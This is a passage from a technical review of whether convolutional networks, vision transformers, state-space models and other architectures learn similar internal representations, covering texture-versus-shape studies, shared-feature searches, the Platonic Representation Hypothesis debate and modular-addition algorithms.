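Some of the 35 networks don't fit a simple division either. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, and Swin is a transformer whose attention works within local windows. On the combined measure, both were close to vision transformers trained to fill in hidden image patches.

A broader survey by Ciernik and colleagues (2024), *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, supports the same conclusion. It compared 64 vision networks on 23 sets of images. The networks clustered most clearly by training objective and showed no obvious clustering by architecture or size. The effects of objective and training data are hard to separate in this survey, because only networks trained on image–text pairs used the very largest collections, and every network trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet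 used labels.

They also found that networks with very different representations can be equally accurate. On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate networks had low CKA. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, accurate networks had similar representations. Varied photographs apparently allow several good solutions, possibly because a background or texture often identifies an object just as well as its outline does.

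Architecture also has little effect in comparisons with the human brain. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that Conwell and colleagues found in 2024 that convolutional networks and vision transformers with matched training predict activity in the human visual system about equally well, and that the training objective and images matter more. Wu and colleagues suspect that the usual measures may be too insensitive to detect a difference.

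These findings are compatible with Raghu's because they concern different layers. Most of the comparisons in which the training objective mattered more than architecture used activations from near the end of the network. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Grigg and colleagues in which label-trained and self-supervised networks had very similar middle layers but different final ones. Comparing only the last layers therefore makes the objective look more important, and it leaves out the layers near the input, where small filters and attention differ most directly.

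In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) tracked how representations change through whole networks. For each image, they found the nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how that neighbour ranked in another layer. Their score is 0 if nearest neighbours always stay nearest and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated. In most pairs of networks, layers at the same relative depth matched best, and low-level features such as colour appeared in earlier layers than the kind of object shown. Representations in ConvNeXt, the only convolutional network in the main comparison, changed irregularly from layer to layer, while those in the transformers changed smoothly. In three successive ConvNeXt layers, the score relative to the middle layer went from about 0.2 to 0.3 and back below 0.2.

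The training objective affected what the networks discarded more than the architecture did. In the early layers of every network, over 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a low-level property with it, such as warm colours or a high density of edges, compared with about 15% expected by chance. This share dropped sharply in the late layers of ConvNeXt and of a vision transformer trained to classify. It stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel. Once a classifier of any architecture has identified the dog in an image, the colour of the lawn no longer helps it choose a label.

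### The dispute over texture and shape

Because convolutional filters are small, we might expect these networks to recognise a cat by its fur more than by its outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so only 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks did so between 17% and 43% of the time.

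The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. The architecture hadn't changed, so convolution alone can't explain the bias toward texture.

Texture is a good pattern to learn on ordinary ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 whose units each receive input from at most 9 by 9 pixels, too few for the outline of most objects. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. The full network scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs and 79.0% on repainted ones. Marty and colleagues' formula adds the bits needed to learn a pattern to its errors on each example. Repainting increases texture's errors so much that shape has the lower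 total.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that images with conflicting shape and texture were an unfair test. The added texture often included colours and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have directed them towards shape. A network can also follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs.

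Burgert and colleagues therefore took ordinary photographs and weakened one kind of information at a time. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when overall shape was disrupted, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. On that last test, people kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern procedure kept 62%. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence.

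Shuffling 36 pieces of an image may simply do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how far apart the 16 classes were relative to the spread within each class. A manipulation that lowers this ratio from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, removes a quarter of the separation between classes. They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at settings that removed similar amounts of separation.

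With this correction, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues infer that the networks rely more on texture after all. But blurring also weakens outlines. In Jiang and colleagues' own checks at one typical setting, it reduced two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values. The smoothing filter that Burgert and colleagues used did no better on the first measure but kept the second at about 86%. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring could therefore be due to missing local shape, which would agree with the 2025 result.

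The correction also depends on the classifier used to measure how much class information an image has lost. Here it was a simple classifier working with features tied to particular regions of the image. Warping moves parts of an object to new places, which may affect that classifier more than it affects a network. The correction would then overestimate how much shape information was removed and make the networks look less dependent on shape than they are. Three other formulas for class separation gave broadly similar trends, but a different set of features might not.

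Jiang and colleagues also compared the convolutional networks with five transformers. The table shows what percentage of their accuracy some of them kept at one blur setting and one warp setting. The researchers had not matched these two settings for how much class information they removed.

| Network | Blurred | Warped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 75.5 | 72.7 |
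| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| DeiT III (vision transformer) | 93.5 | 85.3 |
| Average of five convolutional networks | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Average of five transformers | 83.6 | 84.2 |

The transformers also kept more accuracy over most of the range of blurring at matched settings, and under severe warping. The two kinds of network differed little under mild warping. The transformers' activations also remained better at predicting brain responses to the original photographs.

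This advantage may come largely from training. The plain vision transformer did slightly worse than EfficientNet on blurred images, and some of the other transformers had learned from captions or from filling in hidden patches. In Burgert and colleagues' test of local shape, a new training procedure had raised ResNet-50's score by 34 points. Researchers would have to train both architectures in the same way before they could credit attention with the difference.

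### Searches for shared features

A similarity score doesn't identify the features two networks share. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) searched for individual units in different networks that respond to the same parts of the same images. They compared three versions of ResNet-50 (trained with labels, with captions, and without either), two self-supervised vision transformers, and several image generators. Because the training objective also varied among the ResNets, this search tests convolution against attention more directly than most.

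The researchers started with 1,600 images from one of the generators. They computed how strongly the activations of each generator unit correlated with those of each unit in the other networks, across every position in every image. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. A generator unit counted as shared if it had a partner in every other network, and the researchers merged units that responded alike into one concept.

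About 50 concepts typically emerged for a given set of images and networks. Some were parts of objects, such as a person's head or hand, and others were contours, shading or the colour red. Dravid and colleagues suggest that some visual concepts are inherent in the natural world, so networks learn them regardless of architecture or task. The agreement between ResNets and vision transformers supports this, because a head detector that appears in both can't come from small filters alone.

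However, 50 concepts are few for networks with thousands of units, and the method doesn't show what the unmatched units do. Some matches will always turn up, because the most strongly correlated pair in any two sets of units passes the test. Every concept also had to appear in the image generator, and all the networks were trained on pictures people chose to take and share. The common features may therefore reflect what people choose to photograph as well as the world itself.

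*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) later searched for such units in networks of increasing size. The vision networks it pairs are all transformers, so its matches provide no evidence about convolutional networks.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for features spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each network normally gets its own dictionary, but here three networks shared one dictionary of 6,144 entries. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of all three networks from the entries chosen for one network's activations.

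Over a thousand entries were active about equally often in every network. When one of the hundred or so most important entries was active in one network, it was active in all three on the same part of the image 50–80% of the time. These entries included colours, curves, dog faces and groups of animal faces. Entries that the networks shared more often also tended to contribute more to the reconstruction.

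Thasarathan and colleagues describe some of these concepts as independent of architecture, but they studied only vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT). The shared concepts show that transformers trained with different objectives and data can have features in common, but not that a convolutional network has the same features.

The joint training also favours shared entries, because an entry useful to all three networks reduces the total error most. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each network, only 23% to 38% of the shared entries had a close match in that network's dictionary. The rest may be real features that a separate dictionary divides up differently, or products of the joint training.

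Some entries in the shared dictionary were active only in DINOv2, where they responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. The researchers attribute these features to DINOv2's training, which rewards similar representations for different crops and views of a scene, and possibly to details of its architecture. Extending the dictionary to self-supervised and label-trained ResNets would test whether self-supervised training also produces such features in convolutional networks.

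## Whether representations converge as models grow

The differences between convolutional networks and vision transformers may shrink as networks get larger and better. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different architectures, objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the world that produced them.

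The researchers first compared 78 vision models with various architectures and training objectives. The models that did well on more visual tasks also had representations more similar to one another, as measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. The researchers then ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through a vision model and their captions through a language model, and checked whether the ten nearest neighbours of each image matched those of its caption. The neighbours matched more closely for better language models, although neither kind of model had to be trained on the other's data.

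The highest overlap was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still unexplained.

They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. If it learns this perfectly, the similarity it assigns to two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than by chance. For example, if rain and umbrellas each appear in 1% of moments and appear together in 0.5%, they co-occur 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, and no two events shared either, these frequencies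 would be the same for images and captions, and so would the learned similarities. Real captions don't meet this condition, because they leave out most of what an image shows. The proof also doesn't address the effect of architecture, because it assumes that every learner reaches the perfect solution.

### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence in practice. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for a network that performs many tasks. Larger networks can compute more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to both be able to compute the best representation. Finally, training tends to find simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to get stronger as networks grow.

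The argument from capacity holds only if the network can express the best solution and training finds it. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, training from a random start did not find a far simpler solution that the network could express.

The argument from simplicity depends on the same solutions being simple for different architectures. This was not so in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's counting task, where LSTMs without attention counted and transformers memorised. Wider embeddings strengthened the transformers' tendency to memorise. If each architecture has its own measure of simplicity, a stronger bias towards simplicity could make large networks with different architectures less alike.

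Training on more tasks can push architectures towards the same representation even if they don't share a measure of simplicity. For example, training on examples of many different lengths would make memorising useless for every architecture. But adding tasks helps only if the tasks distinguish between the candidate solutions. Vafa and colleagues' networks, for instance, tended to merge different Othello boards that allowed the same next moves.

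Huh and colleagues also concede that some convergence may come from the choices of the people who build the models. They often want human-like systems, and they prefer designs that run well on the available hardware.

### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the apparent convergence to a statistical artefact. CKA is usually above zero even for unrelated networks, because units in one network correlate slightly with units in the other by chance. Wider networks have more units and so more of these correlations. If two networks of 1,024 units each produce pure noise on 1,024 images, their expected CKA is about 0.5. Real units are correlated with one another, which lowers this figure, but it still tends to rise with width.

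Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance is well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how similar the same two networks look when the pairing of images and captions is random:

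1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle for all layers, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for instance 200.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, from lowest to highest, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold.
5. If the real score s is above the threshold t, report (s − t)/(1 − t). Otherwise report 0.

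After the correction, two unrelated networks score above zero at most 5% of the time, and perfect similarity still scores 1. The correction can change which pair of networks looks more alike. For example, two small networks that score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 get a corrected score of 0.29, while two large ones that score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 get 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction. After it, the correlation was 0.45, and CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because width hardly affects the overlap that two networks have by chance. The models increasingly had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become increasingly similar.

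Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

### Agreement on larger test sets

With only 1,024 images to choose from, an image's nearest neighbours are not very close to it. The nearest neighbour of a photographed car may be the only other car in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. With that many candidates, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

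The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the original test measured agreement on broad categories. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement on the larger collections.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with vision models levelled off among the strongest new ones. The earlier upward trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predicted text or completed everyday scenarios.

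Short captions could explain the poor agreement on details, so the researchers generated descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the order of all the distances, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. More detailed text evidently doesn't make a language model arrange photographs as a vision model does.

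These results don't directly test the effect of architecture, because all the vision and language models in Gröger and colleagues' main comparison are transformers, as are the two models that Koepke and colleagues mainly used. Differences in architecture therefore aren't needed to explain why image and text representations disagree, and some of the agreement may come from their shared architecture.

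### Neighbours, order and distance

Two networks can give every item the same neighbours but different relative distances. Suppose one network places four items at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 2, 5 and 20. The six distances between the items rank in the same order in both, so every item has the same nearest neighbour. But the gap between the last two items is 4 times the gap between the first two in the first network, and 7.5 times in the second.

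*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts how many links two networks' trees share. After the permutation correction, this overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

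You et al. then required the lengths of the shared links to agree too. At one setting, a link whose relative length differed by 10% between the networks counted as about 0.4 of a match. The local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%, and stricter settings flattened the trend with network size. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

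*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models tested, these links made up about 88% of the tree links that two networks shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one.

Shi and colleagues order the tests by strength. If two networks have the same distances between all inputs, they also have the same ordering of those distances, and the same ordering implies the same nearest neighbours, but neither implication works in reverse. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same networks without contradicting each other, because one used a stricter test.

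They also dispute the loss of the global trend. When researchers report the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level of CKA set the threshold. Those are the layers whose activations vary in many directions, and they may not be the ones that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, the correction didn't change the direction of the trend in any of four model families. Whether global geometry converges is therefore still open.

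Even the trend in neighbour overlap can depend on details of the method. In the BLOOMZ family, overlap at the middle layers had a correlation of 0.84 with model size when the activations were prepared using Huh and colleagues' method. With a simpler normalisation, the correlation was −0.92. The trend in CKA also reversed.

Some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported comes from comparing networks at a finer scale, but the size of this effect varies greatly between pairs of networks. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the typical ten-neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Over the same range, their fitted trends imply that pairs of vision models would keep about 42% of their overlap, and pairs of Pythia language models that differ only in their random starts would keep about 96%. Networks that share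 an architecture, a training procedure and data can therefore agree even at a fine scale.

Distances may fail to converge for a more basic reason: the data and the task alone don't determine them. If a network doubles one number in its representation and halves the weight that the next layer gives to it, the distances change but the output stays the same. Shi and colleagues prove for a simple linear network that, under idealised training, the starting weights permanently affect the geometry, however much data the network sees. In their experiments with that network, none of 48 pairs of runs produced matching distances, or even matching neighbours, at any sample size. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the runs matched reliably from about 4,000 examples.

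### State-space models and transformers

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, September 2026) provides a better test of architecture by comparing transformers with state-space models. It pairs Pythia with Mamba, and Falcon with FalconMamba, and records their representations of about 500,000 tokens of educational web text.

The transformers' representations varied mostly along a single direction, while those of the state-space models spread more evenly over the available dimensions. This difference in overall geometry didn't shrink in larger models, at least up to the largest size tested, about 7 billion weights, which counts against the idea that capacity alone makes architectures converge.

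Attention seems to cause the difference. In Jamba2, a hybrid, the dominant direction became stronger after every attention layer and weaker over the Mamba layers that followed. This is good evidence because both kinds of layer share a network, tokenizer and training text. Part of the difference exists without training. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that Mamba's final representations used more dimensions than Pythia's in every run when both models had random weights.

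Facts nevertheless took up a similar number of dimensions in both architectures. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used sentences stating facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the answer from a network's representation, and limited how many dimensions each probe could use. With the same limit, probes on Pythia and Mamba were about equally accurate. Removing the strongest directions also reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both models, so the transformer doesn't store most of these facts in its dominant direction.

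The representations in Mamba and Pythia matched more closely in their details than overall. For facts of one kind, such as occupations, the models' best-matching layers had an average CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for general text. The ten nearest neighbours of single tokens, out of 10,000, also overlapped strongly at corresponding depths. Pythia's neighbourhoods reached this level of agreement with the finished Mamba after about 4% of Pythia's training, whereas its overall geometry took about 25% to settle. Pythia trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so 4% is about 12 billion, which is enough for many differences in inductive bias to fade.

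The two models in each pair share a tokenizer, and Pythia and Mamba were also trained on the same text, a public collection called the Pile, so neither the tokenizer nor the text can explain why the geometry of those two models differs. But these controls also make the agreement less impressive, because it shows only that two architectures learn similar neighbourhoods from the same tokens. Some of the overlap may come directly from the tokenizer, because each model starts every occurrence of a token from the same vector. Two occurrences of "bank" are therefore close together in both models before either has used any context.

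Comparing individual features adds little evidence about convergence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of the features they extracted from a small Mamba model align with features in Pythia. They counted two features as aligned if more than 35% of the tokens that activated either feature activated both. The best match in the study reached only 41%. They chose the threshold after seeing the scores and didn't measure how often unrelated features would pass it.

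Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, used looser controls, comparing Mamba with Pythia and three transformers from other developers, all with between 1 and 2 billion weights. They averaged each model's representations over all the tokens of a short text, so the tokenizers didn't have to match. For each of 160 texts, they checked whether its nearest neighbour among the other texts was the same in two models' final layers. The neighbours matched 39% of the time for pairs of transformers and 23% of the time for Mamba paired with a transformer, compared with 0.6% by chance. On a second set of texts, the rates were 47% and 31%.

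In the final layer, all four pairs that included Mamba had less similar representations than any pair of transformers. This was true even of Mamba and Pythia, which share a tokenizer and training text, whereas transformers from different developers were trained on different text. In this small test, architecture affected the final layer more than training text did. The gap almost disappeared three quarters of the way through the networks. Averaging over tokens may also make Mamba look less similar to the transformers than it is, since its last token separated the categories of text better than the average did.

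Gabriel and colleagues then fitted linear maps that translate one model's representations into another's, and tested whether they could match a text's translated representation to the correct text among 32 candidates. Mamba did no worse than the transformers on this test. The most accurate map, at 97%, was between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2. Mamba's final layer therefore seems to contain much of the same information about these texts as the transformers' final layers, but arranged differently.

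## Arithmetic and hidden-state tasks where the learned structure is known

Researchers know exactly what there is to learn in simple arithmetic and artificial random processes, so when two networks arrange the inputs differently, we can check each arrangement against a right answer. We can't do this with English text or photographs, because nobody knows their complete structure.

### The clock and the pizza

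In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 59, the full table of answers has 3,481 entries of about 5.9 bits each, or about 20,500 bits in total, but a one-line program can print it.

The networks first turn each number into a learned embedding. After training, the embeddings often place the 59 numbers on one or more circles. On such a circle, the number a has the coordinates

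(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k is 17, each number is 17 places further around the circle than the one before it.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer used these circles to add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. It computes the position of a + b on the circle with identities such as

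cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb,

and then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The network has to multiply coordinates of one embedding by coordinates of the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information it collects by weights that it also computes from the tokens.

The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. Their midpoint is

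cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

which lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The later layers double the angle, and the score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

A network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ordinary units can compute an absolute value. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows that trained networks spread this step over many units. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, whose total area is exactly two thirds of cos w(a + b − c).

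The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Using several circles reduces the problem, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

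"The Clock and the Pizza" argued that the form of attention decides which algorithm a network learns for adding two numbers, a and b, modulo a fixed number. It compared two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every token the same fixed weight. The score of the correct answer depends on a − b in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. On a scale where low values indicate strong dependence and 1 indicates none, the transformer with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. Networks that blended the two kinds of attention switched from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

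Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the single-layer transformers and about 10% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number below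 91.

The modulus 59 is prime, so it doesn't split into smaller moduli like this. But each unit in the first layer responds in a wave of a single frequency, and is active for numbers that are close together on the circle with that frequency. Combining several frequencies can widen the gap between the correct answer and the others. On one circle, neighbours are only six degrees apart, so the correct answer scores 1 and the next best 0.994. Adding the clock scores for frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks, gives the correct answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

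McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies learned by clocks, pizzas and fully connected networks also grew logarithmically. For a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all three types favoured frequencies that gave exact remainders. Architecture still affects how many frequencies a network uses. For a modulus of 59, a fully connected network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses all 29 available frequencies, while adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful.

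The description is also very broad. It specifies a few frequencies, and units whose waves are shifted to pick out the right groups, but not how the network combines them. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures and quite different machine code.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim. They examined what the units of the first fully connected layer receive, which in a transformer means just after attention. Each unit receives approximately

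cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the unit has learned. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, these inputs depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Plotted for all pairs of numbers, the two quantities fill a disc, the "pizza". If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs depend on all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one angle for a and another for b.

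Both kinds of transformer formed the disc. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in a group of units with the same frequency, even in the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A simple network that adds the two embeddings also formed the disc. A network that places the two embeddings side by side, with separate weights for each, formed the torus, with about a quarter of the variation in each of four dimensions. Hundreds of further training runs gave the same result. In these experiments, the shape depended on whether the network added its inputs or kept them separate. Attention adds them, whether it is fixed or learned.

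Adding the coordinates for a to those for b projects the torus onto the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard all four networks as using one family of shapes, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Their theorem rules out the clock only by assuming that the units respond in the simple form above, so this conclusion rests on the measurements. The shared disc doesn't remove the difference between 0.17 and 0.85, because those figures describe the networks' outputs rather than this intermediate step. Yip and colleagues explain part of the confusion about outputs. Pizza networks also use circles at twice their main frequencies to help with nearly opposite pairs, which makes their scores depend less on a − b and look more like a clock's.

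Saying whether these networks learned the same algorithm requires specifying which differences count. They all compute the same function, as any networks that solve the task must, and they all combine a few frequencies to find the answer. The two transformers also share the disc, which the side-by-side network lacks, but their outputs depend on a − b to different degrees. Even two runs of the same architecture differ when compared in enough detail.

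### Periods that a probe can't read

Language models also learn circular patterns for numbers, even though nobody trains them specifically on remainders. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models whose tokenizer gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They put the 1,000 embeddings in numerical order and measured how strongly the embeddings varied with each period. There were clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every type of model, including transformers, state-space models, LSTMs and older methods that learn a fixed vector for each word.

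The same peaks, at periods of 2, 5 and 10, appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A network could therefore show the peaks just by recording which numbers are common.

As a stricter test, Fu and colleagues used linear probes to predict a number's last digit from its embedding, scoring them from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. The networks had about 300 million weights and trained on the same ten billion tokens of educational web text. Gated DeltaNet, like Mamba-2, is a modern recurrent network whose update is linear in its state. Muon and AdamW are optimizers.

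| Network | Score with Muon | Score with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

The ranking of the three modern networks depends on the optimizer, since Mamba-2 comes last with Muon and first with AdamW. The LSTM's failure does not depend on the optimizer, because the other networks did well with the same one. The LSTM was somewhat smaller than the others, but changing its depth from twelve layers to four made no difference.

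An example from the paper's proof shows how a clear period can be unreadable. Suppose the embedding of a number is a single value, 5 times its last digit plus B times the rest of the number, so 237 becomes 5 × 7 + B × 23. If B is 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43. A linear probe can divide the line into ten intervals and read every last digit correctly.

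If B is 50, the numbers from 0 to 9 lie between 0 and 45, those from 10 to 19 between 50 and 95, and so on. The last digits now repeat from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can still divide the line into only ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% right, barely better than guessing. But the average position of the numbers ending in 8 is still 5 above that of the numbers ending in 7, and the peak at period 10 is exactly as high as before because it depends only on these averages.

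The probe's success depends on how far apart these averages are compared with the spread among numbers that share a last digit. The LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer, but by this measure its digits were about a hundred times less separable. Its embeddings can still contain information about the last digit when the probe fails, but they aren't arranged so that a short rule can recover it. In the example with B = 50, each number still has its own position, so a lookup table with 1,000 entries would recover every digit.

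Attention alone does not explain the LSTM's lower scores. When Fu and colleagues added skip connections to the LSTM, its score rose to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling odd numbers from even. Skip connections also largely explain the uniform layers of vision transformers.

The data also had a large influence. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but its probe score fell to chance. Replacing a document's numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere gave a score of 29, and limiting the network to one preceding token gave 41. The peaks therefore depend only on how often each number occurs, while the digits become readable because of the words and numbers that occur near each number.

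In large published models, the difference between transformers and state-space models mostly disappears. All eight models tested, which ranged from 124 million to 671 billion weights and included two versions of Mamba, had nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 3, a Mamba model scored 99, a Llama model of similar size scored 74 and GPT-2 XL scored at chance. These models had different training data, so we can't attribute the differences in their scores to their architectures.

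### Addition with different tokens and bases

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition problems and found that the tokenizer mattered a great deal. If each token holds three digits, the sum of two nine-digit numbers takes several tokens. Each output token is the sum of two input tokens plus any carry, modulo 1,000, so the network has to solve modular addition at every position. With either optimizer, it learned embeddings from which a probe could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

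When both numbers and their sum fit into single tokens, the sum never wraps around, so the training examples are the same whether the arithmetic is modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111 and don't favour any particular period. The networks then learned different embeddings depending on the optimizer and the random initialization, and the probes did no better than guessing. On the same six-digit addition task, probes could recover remainders from a network trained with three-digit tokens but not from one trained with six-digit tokens.

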